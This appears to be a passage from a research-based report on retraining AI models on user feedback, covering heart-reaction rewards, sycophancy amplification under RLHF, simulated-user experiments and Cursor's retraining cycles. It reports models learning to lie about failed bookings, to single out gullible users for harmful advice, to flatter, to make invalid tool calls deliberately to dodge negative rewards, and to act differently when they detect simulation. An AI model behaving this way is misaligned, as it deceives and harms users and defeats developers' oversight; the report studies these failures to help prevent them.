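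Finally, the safety reward has to be strong enough to offset the effect of hearts. In the offline tests it did not fully do so, and violations rose by more than a percentage point. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, which would fit a general shift towards complying with requests.

### Setting the weight

Adding a reward reduces the influence of the others. Helpfulness and safety kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three of Meta's versions, but when hearts had a weight of 0.3, the weights added up to 1.3, so helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 54% and safety's from 30% to 23%.

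The offline scores could therefore have dropped because hearts pulled the model away from helpful and safe responses, or because the model had less training in those qualities. Han and colleagues mention both explanations, and they found that hearts conflicted with safety but generally aligned with helpfulness. A fourth version, with the extra 0.3 of weight assigned to a neutral goal, would have helped to separate the causes. If its safety had dropped just as much, the developer could give safety a larger weight and perhaps keep the hearts.

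A weight also sets no minimum standard, so a large gain in hearts can make up for a loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The chatbot could then say goodbye to someone who is leaving, but would gain nothing by saying it to someone who has just arrived. A developer could set a similar minimum for safety, although it would be only as good as the safety reward model.

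Another Meta team decided not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward at all. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several signals, including thumbs-ups, hearts and whether the user replied within ten minutes, and found biases that made such predictions easy to exploit:

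- People often ignored a clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the reward discouraged asking questions.
- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score the topic and ignore the quality of the response.
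- The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team made annotators' preferences the main reward. It used thumbs-ups and continued conversations only to help rank responses when choosing examples for fine-tuning. This optimises the model less strongly for those signals, but they still influence it, since training on the selected examples also reinforces the traits that got them selected.

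A failed release, version 12, showed the team how to tell when training has gone too far. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who were active hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging.

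Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a warning, and looks for disagreement between the two reward models. The 65% limit comes from a small number of releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own limit. They could more easily copy the comparison of two reward models trained on different data, but it protects only the goal that the developer has chosen. Meta's goal was engagement, and an engaging character is not necessarily good for the people who talk to it.

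The design of the heart experiment is its most useful part for a developer starting from scratch. The three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, and one gave them no weight, so the team could attribute the extra farewells to the new reward.

### Who is missing from the feedback

Most users never rate anything, and those who do are not a random sample. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, note that people usually give feedback when something has delighted them or, much more often, gone wrong. They cite their earlier estimate that 83% of one product's responses were satisfactory, although the raw ratings implied 34%.

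Part of the correction is simple. If some topics attract more ratings than others, the developer can calculate the approval rate for each topic and weight it by that topic's share of all conversations:

estimated quality = sum over topics of (share of conversations × share of positive ratings)

Suppose 90% of conversations are about homework and 10% are about making images, but each topic supplies half of the ratings. If 80% of the homework ratings and 40% of the image ratings are positive, the raw average is 60%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%.

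This works only if the people who rate a topic are typical of everyone who asks about it. If unhappy users are more likely to click within each topic, the estimate will still be too low. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a more elaborate method on simulated feedback, where they knew the true quality. Raw averages were wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they gave it rough figures for how often thumbs-ups arrive and how far thumbs-downs outnumber them. Without those figures, the errors were 22 to 33 points. A surplus of thumbs-downs can also mean the product is bad, so the correction depends partly on the developer's judgement.

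Who gives feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the model's behaviour had changed, users had come to trust AI more, or different people had started sending feedback. A developer who retrains on such data could mistake a change in who gives feedback for a change in what users want.

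Differences between groups matter because people prefer different models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

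If younger people also click more often, retraining on clicks will move a model towards their tastes. Petrova and colleagues paid their participants, so their study cannot show who clicks in a real product. A developer can check this by comparing the people who give feedback with all its users, for example by language, country and type of task. It should also check the design of its feedback buttons, because Frik and colleagues found in a review of 32 AI products that hard-to-find feedback tools and unclear wording were common. People who stop using a product also stop giving feedback, so later rounds of training may contain few of their complaints.

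Hostile users can distort feedback too. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch because people had got it to post racist abuse. Xu and colleagues reported that about 30% of those who talked to BlenderBot 3 sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot into misbehaving. The team looked for ways to avoid learning from such users and trained a reward model on crowdworkers' judgements as well as the users' own ratings. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the retrained chatbot's responses to be good, up from 85.3%, and it gave safer responses in difficult conversations.

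## How training for approval changes a model's behaviour

Training on any feedback signal makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Habits that tend to appear in high-scoring responses also become more common, even if nobody meant to reward them. This happened with farewells in Meta's test of heart reactions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which sycophancy increases this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

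### The reweighting formula

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. A large β moves the model far from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance. It is the average of ln(π_new / π_base) over the new model's responses, where π_base(y | x) and π_new(y | x) are the probabilities that the model gives response y to prompt x before and after training.

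At the best balance, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(x, y) − (1/β) ln(π_new / π_base) to have the same value for every response, where r(x, y) is the reward for response y. Solving for π_new gives

π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where e is about 2.718 and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each response's probability by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales.

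Now take any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and let g(x, y) be 1 if a response shows it and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the behaviour's frequency by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x).

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when Cov is positive, which means that responses showing the behaviour tend to have larger weights than the rest.

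For example, suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0.5, and β is 2. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

- Agreeing: 0.3 × e^(2 × 1) = 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22
- Correcting: 0.7 × e^(2 × 0.5) = 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90

The total, Z, is 4.12, so after training the model agrees 2.22 / 4.12 = 54% of the time.

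A mild preference is enough to produce this jump. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model learns a reward gap of 0.5 if people choose the agreeing response over the correction 62% of the time.

A behaviour's average reward does not always predict whether training will make it more or less common, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose instead that corrections always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 3. Agreement then earns only 0.3 on average. Training with β = 0.5 lowers the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 26%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 71%. A developer who sees sycophancy fall at low strength therefore cannot assume that a higher strength would lower it further.

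### Repeated rounds

In a retraining cycle, each version can become the starting point for the next. The table continues the first example, with the same rewards and β = 2 in every round.

| Share of responses that agree | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from the latest version | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Each round starts from the original model | 30% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
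| Each round starts from the latest version, but agreement begins at 1% | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |

Each round that starts from the latest version multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7. In this simple model, only the total amount of training matters, so three rounds at β = 2 have the same effect as one round at β = 6. Restarting from the original model stops the build-up, but the developer then has to train in any improvements from the earlier rounds again.

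A rare behaviour grows slowly at first. If a model starts out agreeing 1% of the time, the first round adds less than two percentage points, which a small test set could easily miss. After five rounds, however, the model would agree 60% of the time.

The percentages in the example are not forecasts for any particular product, because they depend on training reaching the theoretical optimum and on the reward gap persisting. In a real product, the gap could shrink as users tire of flattery, or widen as users who dislike it leave. Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model trained on unlimited data, whereas a real one makes errors that training can exploit.

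### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such gaps exist in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or asks whether the model is sure of its answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user had the higher average score.

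On most of the other prompts, the reward models scored correction higher than agreement, so training should reduce sycophancy there. The team checked this by having a different model write several responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell where correction did. After full reinforcement learning, the model was more sycophantic over the whole set than it had been before.

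The instructions to support the user may also have made those responses more confident and encouraging, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. The reward models were also small, with 0.4 to 7 billion weights, although the larger ones in that range did no better.

Data on human preferences are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three public datasets in which people choose between responses. An AI grader scored how strongly each response agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

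| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of this preference was reasonable, since agreeing is the right response when a user states a correct fact, and all three datasets favoured agreement in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people generally teach models to flatter them. They warn, however, that a model trained on many correct claims might still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

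Chatbot Arena has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, and its voters are the closest of the three groups to the users of a commercial product. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training leads to more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. The Arena result is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions, responses and instructions. A developer whose product learns from its users' ratings could test it by asking users and independent raters to judge the same pairs of responses.

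Using an AI judge in place of people does not necessarily remove the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write an AI judge's scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony guide rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained a small Llama model with one guide that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the emphasised guides produced 0.3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. By 1,000 steps the difference was almost three points (39.9% against 36.9%). The team had picked these 20 values as likely to cause the problem, and 20 values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions.

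### Why sycophantic answers get good ratings

Preference datasets record which response people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute based on a post from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a response that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either was sycophantic or disapproved of their actions.

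The sycophantic responses made people feel more justified, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, fell by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

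Even so, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of coming back with a similar question 13% higher. A developer who replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with return visits might therefore still reward sycophancy.

Each participant saw only one kind of response, as people do in most products, so they had nothing to compare it with. A flattered participant might have thought less of the response if they had also read a good counterargument. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

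Responses written in a neutral, machine-like style affected people's sense of being right and their willingness to make amends about as much as warm responses did. A developer could remove the exclamation marks and compliments from a chatbot's responses and still leave it endorsing bad behaviour.

The experiments measured people's stated intentions right after one interaction, and did not follow up on whether they apologised or came back. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, so it is unclear how people would rate a response that took their feelings seriously but still told them they were wrong. Developers should probably aim for that kind of response.

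Cheng and colleagues tested 11 commercial and open models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit community had found the user at fault. Many products therefore already tend to agree with users when a retraining cycle begins, and a biased reward can amplify that tendency.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

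If the reward favours agreement, the developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the new reward is

r_corrected = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The penalty λ (lambda) is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here m₁ is the average weight, e^(βr), of the agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

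In the worked example, m₁ is e² and m₀ is e, so the logarithm of their ratio is 1 and λ is 1/2. The reward for agreeing is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for correcting, and the model still agrees 30% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction to the reward produces the one closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. In theory, the developer therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model would have learned from the reward.

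The penalty does nothing about the original 30%. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too many resources, so a developer would use one value for all of them. That would hold average agreement steady, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several responses.

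The main difficulty is measuring A. The detector has to identify what the user believes, whether the belief is false and whether the response endorses it. People often imply a belief without stating it, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. A response with no false sentences can still support that belief by leaving out the evidence against it. Even a neutral response may count as support, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

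Detectors can do fairly well on a fixed set of examples. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority judgement of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses. But training against a detector favours whatever the detector misses. Suppose that in the worked example 24% of responses agree openly and 6% agree too subtly for the detector to catch. The penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of open agreement but leaves subtle agreement with its full reward. After three rounds, the detected rate of agreement would have fallen from 24% to 11%, while the true rate would have risen from 30% to 67%.

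A developer who trains with a penalty therefore needs a separate sycophancy test that is not used in training, preferably one that includes some human judgement.

### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a full retraining cycle in which a second language model simulated the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.

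In each round, the simulated users rated conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from unpaired good and bad examples, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
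|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking tickets and tables | News of a successful booking, when the booking tool had secretly failed | Lie that the booking had gone through |
| Advice on a risky choice | Messages that followed a pleasant experience of taking the risk | Play down dangers, such as those of skipping medication after a transplant |
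| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Endorse extreme positions, including political violence |

Before training, the model responded acceptably in almost all of these conversations, except for some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Harmful strategies also emerged when training started from other safety-trained models.

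Williams and colleagues then made the therapy simulation more realistic. Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the team made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings for harmful support. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on its advice.

The model learned to behave badly only with the 2%. It received two nearly identical accounts of a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff and his wife. In one, he was open to feedback, and the model helped him look for the causes of his anger. In the other, he considered the chatbot infallible, and the model told him to shout more often.

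This can happen because the reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes all the information the model has about the user. Suppose 2% of users reward agreement and 98% reward correction, both by the same margin as in the earlier example. After three rounds, the model agrees with the 2% about 90% of the time and with the rest about 2% of the time. The average agreement rate falls from 30% to about 4%, which would look like a large improvement.

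The model could identify gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In further experiments, where half of the users were gameable, it learned to use favourite colour to tell the groups apart when the researchers made that the only clue. It could also use the users' own messages, though less accurately. When the groups differed only subtly or only in the user's second message, the model acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% with the others.

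### Weak detection and failed fixes

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. On one of the sycophancy tests, where a higher score is worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, so this test gave no sign of a change. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original.

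The tests missed the behaviour because their prompts did not resemble the conversations in which the model had learned it. When given conversations like those used in training, an AI judge recognised most of the harmful therapy and political responses. It did worse on the booking and advice conversations, where the harm was subtler. Outside testers rarely have access to conversations like those used in training, so the developer is best placed to run this check.

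The researchers also tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The score on the sycophancy test improved to 0.06, however, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the fix had worked.

The researchers then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, though none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter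 film first. The user would be less likely to discover this tactic than a lie about a booking, which a missing ticket would expose.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. Highly rated conversations that only just pass a filter are therefore worth checking more closely before a developer trains on them.

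Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When the researchers gave trained models a private space for reasoning, they found some signs of deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning contained arguments that the rewarded behaviour was right.

### How far the results apply to real users

The simulation guaranteed that harmful behaviour would be rewarded, because the booking tool always failed and simulated users consistently enjoyed the risks they took. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real products. They did not run such experiments, partly because this kind of advice could harm people.

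Real users also rate far fewer of their conversations than the simulated users, who rated every one. That makes a pattern among a small group harder to learn, although a product with millions of users can still collect many examples of it.

Real users sometimes give a thumbs-up to potentially harmful responses, as Claude's feedback data showed. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, making comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would not reflect that regret.

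Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The model sometimes preferred the response with the greater potential to disempower the user. A general reward for good behaviour may therefore not be enough to offset biased ratings.

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Both rates are well below the 2% of users in the simulation who would reward bad advice, though they are shares of conversations, not of users.

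Chat logs from people with delusions provide similar evidence. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and others that found longer conversations when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people in a deeper crisis may have talked longer and received more endorsement. In either case, a developer who rewarded long conversations would also reward some in which the chatbot endorsed delusions.

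This evidence and the GPT-4o incident make it likely that training on approval can increase sycophancy in a real product. The evidence that deployed chatbots learn from ratings to single out susceptible users is much weaker, because none of these sources documents a case.

Commercial models change how much they agree with a user according to what they know about that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite inappropriate agreement, each written to suit an invented person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question, inappropriate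 agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

Nobody retrained the models for this test, so the profile alone caused the change. In a product that stores facts about its users, training on ratings could strengthen the tendency to agree with them. A test without profiles would underestimate how much the product agrees with people whose details it has saved.

The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately on 14% of questions whose wording suggested the person was open to disagreement, and on 34% of those whose wording suggested the person was not. If people who resist correction also give worse ratings when corrected, training on those ratings would widen this gap.

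## How often to retrain

A developer can train a model on user feedback several times a day or a few times a year. The interval affects which user signals arrive in time for training and how long the developer has to test each candidate model.

Retraining intervals are long partly because large training runs take so much computing time. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that large reinforcement learning runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks at a time. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, announced one such run in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) on 12 August and the next in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) on 21 September, 40 days later. Cursor can retrain much faster because its short cycles only adjust a model that has already completed a long training run.

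| Interval | Example | What the developer can learn before the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 hours | Cursor's Tab model | Whether programmers accepted its suggestions |
| About 5 hours | Cursor's Composer model | Whether they kept an edit at first, and what they wrote next |
| 1 day | A hypothetical daily update | A full day's ratings and complaints |
| 40 days | Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 | Which users are still active after two weeks, and a month's complaints |
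| 2 to 3 months | GPT-4o, with five major updates in about a year | Some slower changes, such as growing dependence on a chatbot |

### Tab: learning when to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit, so the system should sometimes show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a separate filter to hide any suggestion that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the model itself to decide when to make a suggestion, using user reactions from a product that handled more than 400 million requests a day.

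In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the programmer will accept, then showing the suggestion has an

expected reward = 0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance scores −0.15, so the model should show nothing. A developer who wanted a different threshold *t* could score acceptances at 1 − *t* and rejections at −*t*. Choosing 25% means deciding that one useful suggestion is worth three unwanted ones. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

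The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to reject. For example, if they accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would have accepted 300 out of 1,000 and rejected 700. For the same work, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and they would accept about 303 and reject 487.

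The reward does not measure whether the accepted code is good. If programmers accept a suggestion with a security hole 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.35, the same as for a safe suggestion accepted equally often. If the unsafe version is shorter and they accept it 70% of the time, training will favour it.

### Why fresh data makes training more reliable

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The training method requires data from the current model, which rules out the simpler option of training for weeks on one large set of old reactions. Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE estimate how a small change to the weights would affect the average reward over the responses the model gives now. Once an update has changed those responses, the old logs no longer match the model being trained.

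For example, suppose programmers reject most ten-line suggestions and accept most short ones. Training on these reactions shortens the typical suggestion to three lines. If the developer keeps using the same logs, training will keep shortening suggestions, even if users of the new version would now prefer longer ones. In their later account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data makes this kind of overshooting more likely. Old logs also contain no examples of a bad habit that only the latest version has, so training on them cannot discourage it.

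A developer can partly correct for this by weighting each old response by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This works while the two models are similar, but when they differ a lot, a few responses that have become 20 or 50 times more likely can dominate the calculation.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, an infrastructure company that worked on Composer, explained that live feedback is noisy because a real user sees only one response to a task. In simulated training, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. When a real user complains, the response may have been poor or the task may have been very hard. Cursor therefore needs a lot of data for each update to average out the noise.

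### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on longer jobs than Tab. A programmer asks for a change, and the model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of words or code) from people's interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours. Most tasks are short enough that Cursor gets the user's reaction within an hour of the model suggesting an edit.

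Jackson and colleagues report A/B test results for Composer 1.5, a version that Cursor introduced in February 2026.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are small. Cursor gave no margins of error and did not say how long the test ran or how many updates it covered. The first two measures are probably also close to what the training rewarded, so a model that exploited the reward might do well on them, as with thumbs-up ratings in OpenAI's A/B test.

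### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. One involved tool calls, which are instructions to the surrounding software, such as to open a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned that it could avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call on purpose.

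The arithmetic is similar to Tab's. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Broken calls were discarded and had no effect on training, which is equivalent to a score of 0, so they scored better than an honest attempt. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If each one scores −1, an honest attempt scores higher on average. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the behavior.

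The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured more questions even when the request was clear. Cursor's monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses with edits, and the team changed the reward to stabilise that share. Meta's reward for heart emoji, by contrast, halved the number of follow-up questions. Neither reward reflected whether a question would help the user.

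Tab's score of zero for doing nothing was deliberate, and it worked because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. But when someone asks Composer for an edit, an unnecessary question wastes their time.

### Longer tasks need longer intervals

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital in spring 2026 that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between retrainings while it worked out the right training settings. He expected to lengthen it again later, because the model would take on longer tasks. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle replaces the model before anyone has judged the result, so the need for fresh data becomes a reason to wait longer. The feedback may also be more informative, since the user is judging a finished piece of work.

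Cursor's later models continue the move towards longer tasks. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026. SpaceXAI weighted the training of Grok 4.7, released that September, towards problems that take many hours.

User data also reaches these models by a slower route. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering a wide range of interactions between programmers, AI agents and code. The training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, one of the tests Composer's candidates must pass. Cursor removed the code from the data for future models.

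The company has published little about the five-hour cycle since describing it in March 2026. Its announcements of Composer 2.5 in May and Grok 4.5 in July do not mention the cycle, so whether it still runs is unclear. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

### The case for short intervals

When a developer updates a model often, each version usually differs less from the one before. Less can go wrong at once, and engineers who find a fault have fewer changes to check. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, which made the cause of its sycophancy harder to identify.

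Frequent retraining can also get fixes to users sooner. Once Cursor had corrected the reward for broken tool calls, the next version could start making fewer of them within hours. ChatGPT's overuse of goblins lasted longer because the next model was already in training.

Delaying an update leaves known faults in place. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 inadequate responses a day to people in distress and a fix would prevent 700 of them, about the proportion OpenAI reported for its October 2025 update. Testing the fix for another 30 days before release would allow 21,000 avoidable inadequate responses. The extra testing would be worthwhile only if it were likely to prevent more harm than those responses would cause.

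A model that cheats by exploiting a loophole in a simulated task gets a higher score, but a real programmer who needs working code can tell that the code does not work. Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempt to cheat in live use therefore serves as a bug report. Cassano added that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it. Training on live use avoids that problem. It also removes the need to simulate users, who are harder to simulate than computers.

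These are good reasons to prefer short retraining intervals for a coding assistant that makes visible mistakes, and Cursor's modest results also support short intervals.

### Harms that users do not report

The bug-report argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Both of Composer's loopholes arose because the reward did not do this. Monitoring revealed that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, and the team does not say that user complaints exposed either habit.

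A developer does not always need live users to catch cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one task, the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed the code by decompiling a program. Cursor found and diagnosed these workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

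Retraining more often does not guarantee smaller updates. Cassano said that live training was still inefficient and that each update had to be very large. Mistakes in live updates also expose users to bad responses, whereas a failed experiment in a simulation only wastes some of the developer's computing time.

How much a short interval helps depends mostly on who notices the harm and when.

| Harm | Example | Who might notice, and when | Effect of a five-hour cycle |
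|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Code that does not run | The programmer, within minutes | Quick correction |
| Harm that pleases the user | A chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel | Perhaps nobody | Good ratings strengthen the habit |
| Harm to other people | Code that exposes customers' data | The customers, who do not rate the assistant | No correction until someone tells the developer |
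| Late harm | Code that is difficult to maintain | The programmer, months later | Many more versions before the first complaint |

Cheng and colleagues found that people liked sycophantic advice but became less willing to make amends with others after receiving it, so the advice combined two of these harms. Retraining on their ratings every five hours would reinforce such advice sooner than retraining every month.

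A developer who retrains often can release many versions before a harm that is slow to appear is noticeable. If a harm takes 30 days to show, a developer who releases a version every five hours will have released 30 × 24 / 5 = 144 versions by then. At Tab's two-hour pace, the number would be 360.

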